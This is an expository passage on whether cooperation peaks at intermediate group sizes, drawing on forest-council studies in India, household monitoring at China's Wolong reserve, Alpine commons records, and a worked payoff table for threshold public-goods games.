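Capraro and Barcelo looked for a peak partly because several field studies had reported one. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) studied village councils that manage forests in the Kumaon Himalaya in India. Councils can hire guards to stop people from taking too much wood, and Agrawal and Goyal argued that medium-sized groups are the most likely to pay for guards.

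Agrawal and Goyal's argument combines a fixed cost with one that grows with the size of the group. The first guard is a fixed cost because a village can't hire a fraction of one. If a guard costs 1,000 rupees a month and no household will pay more than 20, the village needs at least 50 households. But a larger village has more people to watch, and Agrawal and Goyal assumed that the cost of monitoring rises faster than the number of people. Beyond some size, the extra cost outweighs the extra contributions.

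Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, object that the earlier evidence for such a peak came from plotting collective action against group size without controlling for other factors. A village of 50 households may differ from one of 200 in wealth, forest and distance from a market. Other forest studies also had different results. Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre (2006), also studying the Indian Himalaya, found that larger groups did better, and a study from Nepal found no significant effect of group size.

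### Households guarding a panda reserve

Yang and colleagues had better data from Wolong, a nature reserve in Sichuan, China. From 2001, the reserve paid about 1,100 households to watch for illegal logging. Officials assigned each parcel of forest to between 1 and 16 households, which could not choose their parcel or their partners. If inspectors found illegal logging, every household in the group lost some of its payment, unless the group had reported the culprit.

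Among 156 households, those in groups of eight or nine spent the most time on monitoring, 9.2 working days a year each. Satellite images of 151 parcels showed a similar pattern. Between 2001 and 2007, forest cover increased most, by 15.8%, on parcels shared by nine households.

The assignment was not random, since officials gave distant parcels to larger groups and paid them slightly more. Yang and colleagues checked whether distance or payment could have produced the peak and found no sign that either did. A bigger concern is that both peaks come from quadratic regressions, which can show a peak when the true relationship only levels off. The effect on forest cover remained when the two parcels with the largest groups were left out, but they do not report a separate test of whether results get worse beyond nine households.

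Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects of group size. They estimate that each additional household made free riding 15% more likely but also made groups about 10% more likely to punish free riders, and that strong enforcement cut free riding by 52%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that free riding would rise with each added household at every group size, because stronger enforcement would offset only about a third of the increase. A peak would require the balance between the two effects to change as groups grow, and they did not estimate such a change.

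Enforcement of this kind is impossible in a one-shot game. Wolong's households guarded the same forest for years, could find out who had skipped a patrol, and had to go on living near one another. The peak in Wolong is therefore not evidence for the similar peak in the online game. Capraro and Barcelo suggest that capped benefits may help explain the field results, but they acknowledge that enforcement could produce the same pattern.

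### An upper limit in the Alps

Later research suggests that groups managing shared resources may have an upper size limit. Casari and Tagliapietra (2018), in *Group size in social-ecological systems*, examined records from hundreds of Alpine communities that harvested common property. According to Atlas of Science's summary, *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*, the average size of these communities stayed stable between the 13th and 19th centuries while the region's population more than doubled. Communities that grew too large split into two or more. Communities were similar in size whether they managed forest or pasture, which suggests that the limit did not depend on the resource.

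Casari and Tagliapietra think the limit may come from people's ability to keep track of one another or from the difficulty of making decisions together. Neither matters when people decide once and without discussion. The study also covered only communities that functioned well, so it does not show how often groups of other sizes failed.

### Best for which purpose?

Even within one game, the best group size depends on what people want from the group. Suppose that in Capraro and Barcelo's game, 60% of people in groups of 15 cooperate, and that this rate changes with group size according to their two slopes.

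| Group size | Contribution rate | Expected cooperators | Chance of reaching the full benefit | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 1.1 | 0% | 11.9 cents |
| 10 | 51% | 5.1 | 0.1% | 30.2 cents |
| 15 | 60% | 9.0 | 40% | 47.3 cents |
| 40 | 56% | 22 | above 99.9% | 54.4 cents |
| 100 | 45% | 45 | above 99.9% | 55.5 cents |

Only the contribution rate peaks in groups of 15. The number of cooperators, the chance of reaching the full benefit and the average payoff are all higher in groups of 100. The average payoff is higher because adding members does not reduce anyone else's benefit and a smaller share of the group contributes.

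The group size with the highest cooperation rate would suit an organiser who wants as many cooperators as possible from a fixed number of people. At the rates assumed here, 60 people would include 36 cooperators if divided into four groups of 15, but about 31 in a single group. However, the average payoff would be higher in the single group, at 55 cents compared with 47 cents in the groups of 15.

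In Wolong, each household did the most monitoring in groups of eight or nine, but a group of 16 would still put in more days in total than a group of nine unless its households each contributed less than about 5.2 days a year.

In threshold games with identical members and a fixed threshold, Nöldeke and Peña's results imply that the smallest group that can provide the good is best by most measures. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* suggests that groups could therefore evolve to have exactly as many members as the task requires. A large group might still be preferable if the goal is to have the most contributors and the cost of contributing is low. In the volunteer's dilemma with equal costs, the payoff per person is the same at every group size.

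An intermediate group size can also be the worst. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma examples where costs were private or some people always volunteered, the good was least likely to be provided at an intermediate size.
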